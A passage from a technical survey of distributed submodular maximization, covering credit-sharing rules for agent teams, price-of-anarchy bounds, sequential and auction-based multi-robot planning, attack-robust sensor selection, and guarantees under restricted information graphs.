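Suppose drone 1 starts in the middle and drone 2 on the right, for a total of 11. With marginal-gain credit, neither moves, because drone 1's credit would fall from 10 to 9 if it moved left, and drone 2's would fall from 1 to 0 if it joined drone 1 in the middle. Under Gairing's rule, drone 2 would receive 4.18 in the middle, so it moves there. This reduces drone 1's credit to 4.18, so drone 1 moves to the left target, and the total rises to 19.

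The same incentive can also lower the total. Suppose the left and right targets are each worth 4. The best total is then 14, with one drone at the middle target and the other at the target on its own side. Under Gairing's rule, the drone at the side can raise its credit from 4 to 4.18 by joining the other at the middle target. Neither drone then has a reason to leave, and the total is 10.

| Values (left, middle, right) | Best total | Equilibria with marginal-gain credit | Equilibrium under Gairing's rule |
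|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 1 | 19 | 11 and 19 | 19 |
| 4, 10, 4 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

### What the best equilibrium loses

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, proved that no credit rule of this kind escapes the trade-off. Their formulas cover every rule in which the share never rises as more agents join. If at most k agents can choose the same target, the price of anarchy is 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the largest of the numbers

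j · s(j) − s(j + 1) for j = 1, …, k − 1, and (k − 1) · s(k).

With marginal-gain credit, the term for j = 1 is 1 − 0, so χ = 1 and the guarantee is one half. A larger s(2) lowers this term but raises the next one, 2s(2) − s(3), so s(3) must increase to offset the rise, and so on. Gairing's rule makes all the terms equal. For large k, this gives χ = 1/(e − 1), about 0.582, and a guarantee of 1 − 1/e.

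The price of stability, which is the guarantee for the best equilibrium, is the smallest value of 1/(1 + (j − 1) · s(j)) over all j up to k. Any positive reward for duplication brings it below 1. The loss occurs when, as with the second pair of drones, j agents all prefer a share of one target to separate targets worth slightly less than that share.

| Share for 1, 2, 3 and 4 agents on a target | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
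|---|---|---|
| Marginal gain: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Equal sharing: 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Intermediate rule: 1, 0.333, 0, 0 | 60% | 75% |
| Gairing's rule: 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 | 63% | 63% |

These guarantees apply when any number of agents may share a target. Marginal-gain credit does as well as equal sharing in the worst equilibrium and better in the best, so equal sharing has no advantage here, though it seems fair. The intermediate rule lies on the frontier that Ramaswamy and colleagues derived, so no rule that guarantees 60 per cent in the worst equilibrium can guarantee more than 75 per cent in the best.

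The importance of the best equilibrium depends on how the agents revise their strategies. Agents that simply play best responses may stop at any equilibrium. Some learning rules lead a team to the best one, which is an optimal joint choice when each agent is credited with its marginal gain. These rules can't be fast on every instance unless P = NP.

A second scheme from Ramaswamy and colleagues removes the trade-off by giving each agent a little more information, which it uses to switch between the two rules. The agent looks for uncovered targets that the team could reach through a chain of handovers, in which it takes over a second agent's target, the second agent takes over a third's, and so on until the last agent moves to the uncovered target. If a target at the end of such a chain is worth more than the best one the agent could cover itself, the agent uses Gairing's rule. Otherwise it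 uses marginal-gain credit.

With values of 9, 10 and 1, drone 2 learns that displacing drone 1 would get a target worth 9 covered, so it moves to the middle. With values of 4, 10 and 4, displacing drone 1 would add a target worth no more than the one drone 2 already covers, so the drones keep the best joint choice. The scheme guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimal value even in the worst equilibrium, and an optimal joint choice is always an equilibrium.

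### Finding the best rule with a linear program

Covering is a special case in which a second agent on a target adds no value. If each agent succeeds only with some probability, a second agent does add value, and the best credit rule is different. Paccagnan and colleagues showed how to compute the best rule for any objective in which a target of value v contributes v · w(j) when j agents choose it, where w is a fixed function. A strategy may include several targets.

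The difficulty is that the price of anarchy is a minimum over infinitely many games. Their argument reduces it in four steps.

1. Only two strategies per agent matter, the one it plays in the worst equilibrium and the one it plays in the best joint choice. Deleting all the others leaves the ratio unchanged.
2. Rescaling the target values makes the equilibrium worth exactly 1, so the task is to make OPT as large as possible.
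3. The n equilibrium conditions, one per agent, can be replaced by their sum.
4. A target then matters only through three counts: a agents use it only in the equilibrium, b only in the best joint choice, and x in both. A game reduces to a list of numbers θ(a, x, b), the total value of the targets of each type.

In these terms, the problem is to maximise Σ w(b + x) θ(a, x, b) subject to

Σ w(a + x) θ(a, x, b) = 1,

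Σ [a · s(a + x) − b · s(a + x + 1)] θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0,

with every θ non-negative. The first constraint fixes the equilibrium's value. The second compares what the agents receive in the equilibrium with what they would receive by moving, one at a time, to their optimal strategies. Everything is linear in θ, so a standard solver finds the worst case, and the price of anarchy is 1 divided by the maximum. Step 3 might seem to admit games whose individual conditions fail, but Paccagnan and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the answer.

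Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. This dual stays linear even when the shares s(1), …, s(n) are treated as unknowns. Solving one program with n + 1 unknowns and about 2n² constraints therefore gives both the best credit rule and its guarantee.

Paccagnan and Marden applied the method to ten agents that each succeed with probability 0.8. They compared the guarantees with the worst equilibria in 100,000 random instances, each with eleven targets and two options per agent.

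| Credit rule | Guarantee | Worst ratio in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal gain | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Equal sharing | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Best rule from the linear program | 68.8% | 80.2% |

The best rule guarantees more than 1 − c/e, which is about 63 per cent here because the curvature is almost 1. This is consistent with the limit of Sviridenko and colleagues, which applies to arbitrary submodular objectives, because the linear program relies on f being a sum over targets with a known w.

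Gairing's rule, which has the best worst-case guarantee, beat equal sharing in the test with storage nodes, both on average and in the worst instances. It is less clear what the designed rules guarantee when agents keep revising their strategies without settling. Vetta's bound still holds for such agents, but Paccagnan and Marden could confirm that their sharper guarantees hold only in the case of equal sharing.

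### When agents see only part of the game

Under credit rules for covering, an agent needs to know only the values of its own targets and how many other agents are on each. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that using f itself as every agent's utility would require each agent to know the whole system and would still guarantee only one half, less than Gairing's rule guarantees with local information.

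Grimsman and colleagues report that, in the submodular resource allocation games Jason Marden analysed, the guarantee for equilibria falls from 1/2 to 1/n when the n agents have only local instead of global information. For 20 agents, it falls from 50 to 5 per cent.

When agents can't observe one another, the team's value can fall to about 1/n of the optimum. Suppose each of n agents can take either a private target worth 1 or a common target worth slightly more. All of them take the common target, so the team collects about 1 when it could have collected about n. The ratio can't fall below 1/n if each agent takes the strategy with the highest value on its own, because the best single strategy is always worth at least OPT/n. In covering, an agent can work out all the overlap that affects its gain from the number of agents on a target. When an agent can't observe the overlap, it may keep treating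 its strategy as useful, and the team can stay in a poor equilibrium.

### Updating all agents at once

Revising one at a time is slow in a large team, but agents that all revise at once may never settle. This happens to the drones with targets worth 4, 10 and 4 if they use marginal-gain credit and each starts on its own side. Both see that the middle is free and move there, then each finds that it adds nothing and moves back. The total alternates between 8 and 10 and never reaches 14.

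In *Jacobi-Style Iteration for Distributed Submodular Maximization*, Du, Qian and colleagues (2020) avoid this by having the agents adjust their choices gradually. (In numerical analysis, a Jacobi iteration updates all variables at once from their previous values.) As in continuous greedy, each agent keeps a probability for each of its strategies, but the probabilities sum to 1 from the start. In every round, all agents do the following at the same time.

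1. Draw M strategies at random from their own probabilities and send them to all the others.
2. Combine each of their own strategies with the M sets of strategies received, evaluate f for each combination, and take the average. This estimates the derivative of the expected value of f with respect to that strategy's probability.
3. Add a small multiple γ of these averages to their probabilities, and replace the result with the nearest valid list of probabilities.

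Du and colleagues prove that the agents converge to an equilibrium in definite strategies if γ is small enough, M is large enough and every agent always has a unique best response. This equilibrium is worth at least half of OPT, by the argument above.

The random draws help here. With exact derivatives, the updates could stop with each drone choosing the middle target with probability 0.6, where both of its options look equally good. Random draws keep the estimates changing as long as any agent is undecided, so the probabilities keep moving. Once every agent has settled on one strategy, all the draws are the same and the noise disappears, and the updates also stop if that joint choice is an equilibrium.

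The same convergence result holds when the draws an agent receives are delayed by up to a fixed number of rounds. Agents can therefore relay draws through any connected network, where the delay depends on the number of links between two agents, but each agent has to store the latest draws from all other agents.

Du and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. Ten agents each picked one of 1,160 films, and the objective was the number of users who liked at least one picked film. With M = 3 and direct links between all agents, the agents settled after about 350 rounds on a set of films, at least one of which was liked by 10,700 of the 11,842 users, so the result is at least 90 per cent of OPT. The method also converged on sparser networks, including a line of ten agents, but needed more rounds.

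The test does not compare the Jacobi-style method with sequential greedy, which would be a demanding benchmark. Because all agents choose from the same films, sequential greedy guarantees 65 per cent of the optimal value here, and it finishes after ten turns. Each agent evaluates f about 1,160 times under sequential greedy, compared with roughly 1.2 million times over 350 rounds of the Jacobi-style method. Simultaneous updates can save time only if the number of rounds grows more slowly than the number of agents, and Du and colleagues left the analysis of the method's complexity to future work.

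## 2009 to 2021: robot teams that plan in turn

Moving robots rarely have time for hundreds of rounds of revision, so robotics researchers have often had each agent choose only once, in turn. A strategy here is usually a whole trajectory, and f measures how much the team will learn from the sensor readings it takes along the way. Each robot's own choice is hard because there are too many trajectories to compare one by one. A robot that can move in five ways at each of ten steps has almost ten million.

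### Why sensing has diminishing returns

Computing f takes three models. The motion model gives the positions that each trajectory passes through. The sensor model gives the probability of each possible reading from a position, and the target model describes what the team believes about the world beforehand. Let θ be the unknown quantity, such as a map or the positions of some targets, and let Y(S) be all the readings taken along the trajectories in S. A common objective is the mutual information between the two,

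f(S) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y(S)),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. This is the expected drop in uncertainty about θ. It is zero without readings, and more readings never raise the expected uncertainty, so f is normalised and monotone.

Mutual information is symmetric, so f(S) also equals H(Y(S)) − H(Y(S) | θ). The first term has diminishing returns, because a reading is easier to predict when one already knows more of the others. The second term is the uncertainty left in the readings once θ is known, which is sensor noise. If the noise in each reading is independent, this term is a sum over readings. Subtracting it then lowers a reading's marginal gain by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the set, so f is submodular.

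For example, suppose several robots measure the same Gaussian quantity, each with noise as large as the initial uncertainty. Then k readings give ½ log₂(1 + k) bits of information about it. The first reading adds 0.50 bits, the second 0.29 and the third 0.21.

Shared noise can break the pattern of diminishing returns. Suppose one robot measures water temperature with a sensor that has an unknown drift, and a second robot measures only the drift. The second reading tells us about the temperature only when combined with the first, so its marginal gain rises once the first is available.

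Mutual information is also an average over possible readings. An actual reading can increase uncertainty, for instance when a robot that was almost sure a corridor was empty sees an ambiguous shape there, so the entropy reduction a team actually achieves is not always monotone. This problem does not arise in linear Gaussian models, where the remaining uncertainty depends on where the robots measure but not on the values they read. Robots can then compute the reduction before they move.

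Covered area is always monotone and submodular, and it is closely related to mutual information. If a sensor has no noise and the cells of a map are independent, seeing a new cell removes exactly that cell's uncertainty, so the expected information is a weighted count of new cells. Micah Corah and Nathan Michael build on this connection in *Volumetric Objectives for Multi-Robot Exploration of Three-Dimensional Environments* (2021). Coverage loses its diminishing returns if a point counts only after two cameras have seen it from different angles, as in some forms of 3D reconstruction, because the point's value then comes entirely from the second view. Subtracting the energy each trajectory uses from f keeps f submodular but may make it non-monotone.

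### Sequential allocation

In *Efficient Informative Sensing using Multiple Robots*, which first appeared in 2009, Singh, Krause and colleagues (2014) plan paths for robots that monitor lakes and rivers, for instance to track algae growth. They divide the water into a finite set of locations. Measuring and travelling between locations both use energy, and each robot must travel from a given start to a given finish within an energy budget B. A Gaussian process models the values at all locations as jointly Gaussian, so measuring at one location also reduces uncertainty about correlated ones.

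Singh and colleagues maximise the mutual information between the locations that the robots visit and those they don't. This objective is submodular but only approximately monotone, since it would be zero if the robots visited every location and left nothing to predict. Singh and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for their purposes.

Their method, sequential allocation, runs a single-robot path planner once per robot. Each run takes the locations on earlier robots' paths as given and looks for a path that adds as much new information as possible. This is sequential greedy, except that the planner may not find the best path, only one guaranteed to achieve at least a fraction α of the largest marginal gain available.

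The proof for sequential greedy needs one change. In the earlier notation, robot i's strategy xᵢ was at least as good as its strategy oᵢ in a best joint choice. Now

f(Aᵢ₋₁ ∪ {oᵢ}) − f(Aᵢ₋₁) ≤ (1/α) · [f(Aᵢ₋₁ ∪ {xᵢ}) − f(Aᵢ₋₁)].

Summing over the robots gives OPT ≤ f(A) + f(A)/α, and therefore

f(A) ≥ α/(1 + α) · OPT.

An exact planner guarantees the team the usual one half of the optimum. A planner that guarantees only half of the best gain still guarantees the team one third, which is more than the quarter given by multiplying one half by one half. These guarantees hold for any number of robots. If all the robots share the same start and finish, they have the same options, and the guarantee improves to 1 − e^(−α), where α is the fraction of the best gain that the planner guarantees. For α = 0.5, this is 39 per cent.

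The planner must achieve α for every robot's problem, including those where earlier paths have already collected much of the information. Singh and colleagues note that the remaining gain is also normalised, monotone and submodular, so a planner designed for all such objectives meets this requirement.

Finding a planner with a good α is difficult. Singh and colleagues show that an obvious rule, repeatedly adding the location with the most information per unit of travel, can do arbitrarily badly. A robot may spend its whole travel budget on mediocre locations nearby and never reach a more informative cluster further away.

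Chandra Chekuri and Martin Pál's recursive-greedy algorithm, from 2005, avoids this problem. It tries every location as the midpoint of the path and every way of dividing the budget between the two halves. For each combination, it applies the same procedure to the first half, then to the second half given the first. If the best path has k locations, α = 1/(1 + ⌈log₂ k⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 16 locations, α is one fifth, so the team is guaranteed at least one sixth of OPT.

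The running time grows roughly as the product of the number of locations and the budget, raised to the logarithm of the number of locations. With 64 locations the exponent is already 6. Singh and colleagues reduce the work by grouping nearby locations into cells, planning a route over the cells and choosing measurements within each cell greedily. They also abandon a partial route once an upper bound shows that it can't beat the best route so far. In August 2007 they used the method at a lake and at the confluence of the Merced and San Joaquin rivers in California, where a cable-based robotic system moved sensors through a vertical cross-section of the water.

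Sequential allocation can use other planners. In 2015, Nikolay Atanasov and colleagues published a search method for tasks such as multi-robot mapping. It discards a partial trajectory if others that end nearby are about as informative, and the robots again plan one after another. In *Anytime Planning for Decentralized Multirobot Active Information Gathering* (2018), Schlotfeldt, Thakur and colleagues developed this method into a planner that quickly finds a usable trajectory and improves it while time allows.

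### Planning in a few rounds

When robots plan in turn, the last one has to wait for all the others. If each robot takes one second to plan, a team of 32 takes 32 seconds. Exploring robots face this delay repeatedly because they have to replan as their map changes.

Corah and Michael (2017), in *Efficient Online Multi-robot Exploration via Distributed Sequential Greedy Assignment*, fix the number of planning rounds instead. In each round, a subset of the robots settles its plans, accounting for plans from earlier rounds but not for each other's. Two robots in the same round may therefore choose to map the same room.

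The cost of this is easy to add to the proof. Let E be the total amount by which the robots' expected gains exceed the gains they really contribute. The expected gains then sum to f(A) + E, so OPT ≤ 2 f(A) + E and

f(A) ≥ (OPT − E)/2.

Corah and Michael tested the method in simulated exploration of a confined, cluttered environment with 4 to 32 robots. Each robot planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible trajectories and concentrates on the promising ones. They compared the method with sequential greedy using the same planner. With two or three rounds, the loss from redundant readings stayed close to zero. The method matched or exceeded the objective values of sequential greedy, reduced map entropy at least as well, and computed plans two to six times faster.

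Corah and Michael's journal version, *Distributed matroid-constrained submodular maximization for multi-robot exploration* (2019), keeps the same form of guarantee. A designer can't know the guarantee before the robots have planned, because E depends on their plans. E could be large in cramped spaces, and Corah and Michael later grouped robots at random to bound it in advance.

Teams that can plan centrally avoid E. *Multi-Sensor Next-Best-View Planning as Matroid-Constrained Submodular Maximization* (2020) uses central planning to choose where sensors look next, with at most one trajectory per robot.

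### Auctions without an auctioneer

In an auction, the robots' bids determine the order in which they choose. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed two auctions that need no central auctioneer. In the simpler one, each robot takes one task, and each task needs only one robot. Every robot has a score for each task and keeps a list of the highest bids it knows of. The robots repeat two steps.

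1. A robot without a task bids its own score on the best task for which that score beats the highest bid it knows.
2. Neighbours exchange their lists and keep the higher bid for each task. A robot that finds it has lost its task bids again.

No robot can beat the highest bid in the team, so the pairing of that bidder with its task becomes permanent once the bid has reached every robot. The highest-scoring pairing among the remaining robots and tasks then becomes permanent, and so on. This produces the same assignment as a central greedy algorithm. Its value is at least half of OPT, because each pairing blocks at most two pairings in the best assignment, one with the same robot and one with the same task, and neither has a higher score.

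In the second auction, a robot bids for several tasks and builds an ordered bundle, so its strategy is the bundle. If it loses a task, it also gives up every task it added later, because it scored those tasks assuming it would do the lost task first.

This works if adding a task to a bundle never raises the score of another task. Deliveries can violate this condition. Once a robot has agreed to take a parcel to a remote building, a second parcel for the same building requires almost no extra travel, so its score rises. The robots can then keep changing their bids without reaching agreement.

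Choi and colleagues prove that, under their conditions on the scores, both auctions reach an assignment in which no two robots hold the same task. This holds even if the network changes or the robots have inconsistent information about their surroundings. In numerical experiments, the auctions converged faster than earlier auction methods and found better assignments.

In these auctions, each robot's scores depend on its own tasks. Sensing is harder because two trajectories can view the same ground, so one robot's choice changes the value of another's even when they never compete for a task. An auction for such an objective has to use marginal gains as bids, and these change whenever an earlier choice changes.

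### Planning for the loss of robots

A robot's camera may fail, or an attacker may block it. Sequential greedy is vulnerable to this because it avoids overlap, so no other robot watches the area that camera covered.

Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Attack-Robust Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Planning*, assume that the team can lose up to K sensors. The robots choose a joint plan S, an attacker sees it and removes the K strategies whose loss hurts most, and the team keeps the value of the rest. The objective is to choose S so as to maximise

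min f(S \ R) over all R ⊆ S with |R| ≤ K.

The attacked robots can still relay messages, and the team knows K but not which sensors it will lose.

This worst-case value doesn't have diminishing returns. With K = 1, the first robot adds nothing because the attacker can remove it, but a second robot may add a lot. Maximising this value greedily therefore gives no basis for choosing the first robot's strategy.

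Zhou and colleagues build on a centralised algorithm that handles this with a "bait" set. The algorithm fills this set with the K robots whose best strategies are worth most on their own, and assigns them those strategies. The remaining robots then choose greedily as if the bait robots did not exist.

Suppose robot 1 can see ten targets. Robot 2 can see either six of these or five others. Robot 3 can see either the same six or four that no other robot can see. One robot may be lost. Under sequential greedy, robots 2 and 3 avoid robot 1's targets, so robot 2 takes the five and robot 3 takes the four. If robot 1 is treated as bait, the other robots ignore its targets when choosing, so robot 2 takes the six and robot 3 takes the four.

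| Plan | Targets seen if no robot is lost | Targets seen after the worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential greedy | 19 | 9 |
| Bait, then greedy | 14 | 10 |
| Each robot ignores the others | 10 | 6 |

Ten is the best possible value after the worst loss. The team pays for it with five targets whenever no attack comes.

The guarantee depends on the curvature c. Each surviving strategy keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of its stand-alone value, so the survivors together are worth at least 1 − c times the sum of their stand-alone values. If the attacker removes j robots outside the bait set, at least j bait robots survive, and each has a stand-alone value at least as high as that of any robot it replaces. The survivors' stand-alone values therefore sum to at least the value of the whole greedy part.

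The greedy part reaches at least half of the maximum value that the n − K robots outside the bait set could achieve. The best worst-case value can't exceed this maximum, because the attacker could remove exactly the bait robots' strategies from the optimal plan. The algorithm therefore guarantees (1 − c)/2 of the best worst-case value.

Robots that ignore one another have a better guarantee, 1 − c, which Zhou and colleagues credit to an observation by Corah. Each robot picks the strategy with the highest value on its own, so that strategy is worth at least as much alone as the one the robot would have in the optimal plan. This holds for whichever robots survive, and overlap can reduce their combined value by at most a fraction c. With c = 0.5, the bait algorithm guarantees 25 per cent of the optimal value, compared with 50 per cent for robots that ignore one another.

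This reversal comes more from the proofs than from the plans, since a bound based on stand-alone values doesn't count the benefit of avoiding overlap. Zhou and colleagues report that ignoring teammates does worse in practice. Both guarantees also fall to zero when c = 1, which happens whenever two robots can cover exactly the same targets. The simulations are therefore the main evidence in many tracking tasks.

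### Two distributed versions

Zhou and colleagues' distributed algorithm divides the team into cliques, groups in which every robot can communicate directly with every other. The robots form the cliques by comparing lists of neighbours, and each clique then runs the bait algorithm independently. The procedure takes four rounds of communication, whatever the size of the team, and works even if the network is disconnected. Dividing a team into m equal cliques cuts the time spent evaluating f by a factor of about m² compared with central planning, because each clique has fewer strategies to compare and the cliques work in parallel. The guarantee is still (1 − c)/2.

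The number of the K attacks that will hit each clique is unknown, so every clique prepares for all K. In one example with 15 robots, five cliques and K = 2, nine robots become bait. An improved version lets robots compare their best single strategies with those of others up to three links away. A robot that isn't among the top K in this neighbourhood can't be among the top K in the whole team, so it stops being bait and coordinates with its clique.

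The first test used Gazebo, a simulator that models robots' physical motion. Ten drones tracked 50 moving ground targets for 50 rounds, and in each round an attacker blocked the four cameras whose loss would harm tracking most. Each drone could move in one of four directions or stay still, and each flew at its own altitude so that no two could collide. If collisions were possible, one drone's choice would rule out some of another's, and the constraint would no longer be a partition matroid.

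The clique algorithm covered an average of 18.8 targets per round and the central bait algorithm 17.1, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Ordinary central greedy covered significantly fewer targets than the clique algorithm. The clique algorithm was also about 60 times faster than the central bait algorithm, but Zhou and colleagues estimated its time by dividing the total running time on one laptop by the number of cliques. A real team would have to wait for its slowest clique.

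Larger simulations had 10 to 100 robots, 100 fixed targets and up to three quarters of the robots under attack. The clique algorithm ran 10 to 100 times faster than the central algorithms and tracked almost as many targets as the central bait algorithm. Finding the worst attack is NP-hard, so the attacker in these tests used a greedy method to choose which robots to attack and may have missed more damaging combinations. The improved version tracked significantly more targets than the original in separate tests with 20 robots and 6 attacks, and with 100 robots and 30 attacks.

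*Distributed Resilient Submodular Action Selection in Adversarial Environments* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the whole team coordinated. The robots first share the highest stand-alone values until they agree on the K bait robots. The others then hold what amounts to an auction, bidding their marginal gains. Each robot keeps an ordered list of strategies, along with the gain each one adds to those before it. If a robot's best strategy would add more at some position than the one listed there, the robot puts its own strategy in that position and deletes everything after it, because the later gains no longer hold. The lists converge to the plan that a central bait algorithm would choose.

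This takes many more messages. The number of steps is at most (2n − 2K + 3) times the network's diameter, the number of links between the two robots furthest apart. For 50 robots in a line with K = 25, the bound is 2,597 steps, compared with four for the clique algorithm.

Liu and colleagues state their guarantee as the largest of (1 − c)/(1 + c), 1/(1 + K) and 1/(n − K). The argument above gives (1 − c)/(1 + c) when the curvature bound for greedy replaces one half. The fraction 1/(n − K) holds even when c = 1, because a surviving bait robot is worth at least as much as any single strategy of the n − K others. But 1/(1 + K) is too high for teams with one choice per robot, as an example with four robots and K = 1 shows.

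- Robot 1 can see 103 targets.
- Robot 2 can see 102 of those or 100 new ones.
- Robot 3 can see a separate group of 101 targets or 100 new ones.
- Robot 4 can see 100 of the targets in robot 3's group of 101, or a single new one.

Robot 1 becomes the bait. Robots 2 and 3 take 102 and 101 targets, leaving only one new target for robot 4. If the attacker removes robot 3, the team sees 104 targets. Under the optimal plan, robots 2, 3 and 4 see 100 separate targets each, and the team still sees 300 after the worst loss. The team therefore achieves 35 per cent of the optimum, below the stated bound of 50 per cent. Dividing the second fraction by 1 + c corrects the bound.

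Liu and colleagues simulated robots, each with four possible moves, exploring a field where some areas mattered more than others. They ran 200 trials with five robots and three attacks, few enough to compute both the best plan and the worst attack exactly.

| Method | Lowest share of the optimal value in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 77% |
| Separate bait planning in groups | 75% |
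| Central greedy, ignoring attacks | 55% |
| Random choice | 35% |

For this team size, the third fraction guarantees 50 per cent, so the worst trial was well above the bound. Planning for attacks made much more difference than coordinating across groups. Liu and colleagues' method also did best on average with 30, 40 and 50 robots, when a greedy attacker disabled between half and three quarters of the sensors.

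Both distributed versions assume that an attack disables a robot's sensor but leaves its radio working. Liu and colleagues leave attacks on communication to future work. Such attacks could force some robots to plan without knowing what their teammates had already covered.

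## 2016 to 2020: the cost of not seeing earlier choices

When agents can't see every earlier choice, how much the team loses depends on who sees whom. Gharesifard and Smith began to quantify this loss in 2016. In their model, each agent chooses once, in order, by the local greedy rule. A link in the information graph means the later agent sees the earlier one's choice.

The guarantee of an information graph is 1/2 if every agent sees all earlier choices and 1/n if no agent sees any. Most real networks fall between these two cases.

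### Groups that see one another

A clique is a group of agents in which each member sees all the earlier members. Let w be the size of the largest clique. Gharesifard and Smith proved that the team reaches at least 1/(n − w + 2) of OPT.

A short proof starts from the one for sequential greedy. Let A be the team's full choice and eᵢ the gain that agent i expects, given the choices it sees. The earlier proof, with these expected gains in place of the real ones, gives

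OPT ≤ f(A) + Σᵢ eᵢ.

When every agent sees all earlier choices, the expected gains sum to f(A). Otherwise they can sum to more, because two agents may count the same value; the excess is the term E in Corah and Michael's bound. Double counting can't happen within a clique, so the members' expected gains sum to at most the value of the clique's own choices, which is at most f(A). Each of the other n − w agents has an expected gain of at most f(A). Therefore OPT ≤ (1 + 1 + n − w) f(A), which is the stated bound.

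In their proof, Gharesifard and Smith apply the one-half guarantee to the clique separately. That step can fail when a clique member also sees an agent outside the clique and gives up a valuable strategy because that agent has already covered it. The bound still holds because the argument above remains valid with such links.

If the team consists of k separate cliques, Gharesifard and Smith guarantee 1/(2k), since each clique reaches at least half of what it could achieve alone. Adding up expected gains gives a better bound, 1/(k + 1), because each clique contributes at most f(A) to the sum. For five cliques, this raises the guarantee from 10 to 17 per cent.

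### Colouring the graph

Gharesifard and Smith built difficult instances from colourings to find out how bad a graph can be. A colouring gives each agent a colour so that no two linked agents share one. The smallest number of colours needed is the graph's chromatic number χ.

Suppose each agent chooses between a private target and a common target shared by all agents of its colour, and every target is worth 1. Agents of the same colour can't see one another's choices, so both options look equally good, and in the worst case every agent takes its colour's common target. The team then collects χ, while the private targets would have given n. The guarantee is therefore at most χ/n.

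One example graph has eight agents, a largest clique of five and a chromatic number of five, so the guarantee is at least 1/(8 − 5 + 2) = 1/5 and at most 5/8. The captions of the graph's two drawings list a lower bound of 1/6, which is valid but weaker than the formula's 1/5.

Computing χ is NP-hard, so Gharesifard and Smith also give a bound that can be computed in time proportional to the size of the graph. All agents choose from the same numbered list of items, each worth 1, and each agent takes the first item that it hasn't seen anyone take. The number of different items taken, divided by n, is an upper bound on the guarantee. The items act as colours, but this procedure may use more than necessary. On another eight-agent graph, it uses five when two are enough, so it gives a bound of 5/8 instead of 2/8.

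The same list shows that a guarantee of k/n requires at least k(k − 1)/2 links, because an agent takes item k only if it has seen others take the first k − 1 items. For ten agents and a guarantee of one half, this lower bound is ten links, but the agents need 44.

### The fractional independence number

The colouring bound can be far higher than the true guarantee when many agents can't see each other's choices. Suppose 50 agents form a clique and another 50 have no links at all. Fifty colours are enough for this graph, so the colouring bound is 50 per cent. But the 50 agents without links might all take the same target while the clique has nothing valuable to do, so the guarantee can't exceed 2 per cent.

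Grimsman and colleagues therefore look at the largest set of agents in which nobody sees anybody else. Its size b is the independence number. Their theorem uses a fractional version, which gives each agent i a weight zᵢ and solves a linear program:

maximise Σᵢ zᵢ

subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ 1 over the members of every clique, and zᵢ ≥ 0.

The maximum is the fractional independence number a. If all weights had to be 0 or 1, the maximum would be b, because each clique could contain at most one agent of weight 1. The two numbers are often equal. The smallest exception is a ring of five agents, each linked to its two neighbours. Here b is 2, but giving every agent a weight of one half yields a = 2.5.

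The theorem states that the guarantee lies between 1/(a + 1) and 1/a.

For the lower bound, Grimsman and colleagues use the dual program. It gives each clique C a weight y_C ≥ 0 so that the cliques containing any given agent have a total weight of at least 1, and it makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. By linear programming duality, the minimum is again a. With these weights,

Σᵢ eᵢ ≤ Σ_C y_C · (sum of eᵢ over the members of C) ≤ Σ_C y_C · f(A) = a · f(A).

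The first step counts each agent's expected gain at least once, and the second holds because the expected gains in a clique sum to at most f(A). So OPT ≤ (1 + a) f(A). Both clique bounds above are special cases where each clique has weight 0 or 1.

For the upper bound, agent i chooses between two strategies uᵢ and vᵢ, each worth zᵢ on its own. The v strategies never overlap, while the u strategies together are worth at most 1:

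f(S) = min(1, Σ zᵢ over the uᵢ in S) + Σ zᵢ over the vᵢ in S.

(The published formula has "max" in place of "min", which would give the empty set a value of 1.) If every agent finds its two strategies equally good and takes uᵢ, the team gets at most 1. The v strategies would have given a value of a, so the ratio is at most 1/a.

This argument has a gap. Agent i is indifferent only if its own weight and the weights of all the agents it sees sum to at most 1. The linear program ensures this for cliques, but an agent may see two others that can't see each other. In the ring, if agent i sees both neighbours take their u strategies, their weights already reach the limit of 1, so agent i prefers vᵢ. Weights of 0 and 1 avoid the problem, so the guarantee never exceeds 1/b.

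The bound 1/a, however, can fail. Take a ring in which agent 3 sees agent 1, agent 4 sees agents 1 and 2, and agent 5 sees agents 2 and 3. Write h(1, 2) for the value of the choices of agents 1 and 2 together, and so on. Then

e₁ + e₃ = h(1, 3), e₂ = h(2), e₄ ≤ f(A) − h(1, 2), e₅ ≤ f(A) − h(2, 3).

By submodularity and monotonicity, h(1, 2) + h(2, 3) ≥ h(1, 2, 3) + h(2) ≥ h(1, 3) + h(2). The five expected gains therefore sum to at most 2 f(A), not 2.5 f(A). For a team of three such rings, OPT ≤ 7 f(A), so the guarantee is at least 1/7. This contradicts the theorem's upper bound, which is 1/7.5 because a = 7.5. The theorem's lower bound still holds, and the whole theorem holds whenever a and b are equal.

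### One missing link

When a = b, the theorem only places the guarantee between 1/(b + 1) and 1/b. Grimsman and colleagues show that it is exactly 1/(b + 1) if some agent outside a largest unseeing set sees a member of that set.

In the bad instance, each member of the set can take a private target or a common one, all worth 1. The outside agent can take the common target or a worthless one. The member it sees takes the common target, so the outside agent would gain nothing from that target and takes the worthless one. The other members can't see that anyone has taken the common target, so they take it too. The team collects 1, while the best joint choice is worth b + 1. By this rule, the pattern of restricted sight in the example with four agents and five targets has a guarantee of exactly one third.

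The two papers differ on what happens when one link is missing from an otherwise complete graph. The largest clique then has n − 1 members, so Gharesifard and Smith's bound drops from one half to one third. They explain that their bound assumes nothing about how much each agent contributes, so the agent left out of the clique may contribute more than all the others together.

Grimsman and colleagues find that the guarantee does fall to one third for every missing link except the one between the last two agents. Without that link it remains one half. Let B be the choices of the first n − 2 agents. Both of the last two agents see all of B, so the usual argument can start from B instead of A, and it gives

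OPT ≤ f(B ∪ {xₙ₋₁}) + f(B ∪ {xₙ}) ≤ 2 f(A).

The last two agents can therefore choose at the same time without weakening the guarantee. If any other pair can't see each other's choices, at least one later agent sees the choice of one of them, and the bad instance applies.

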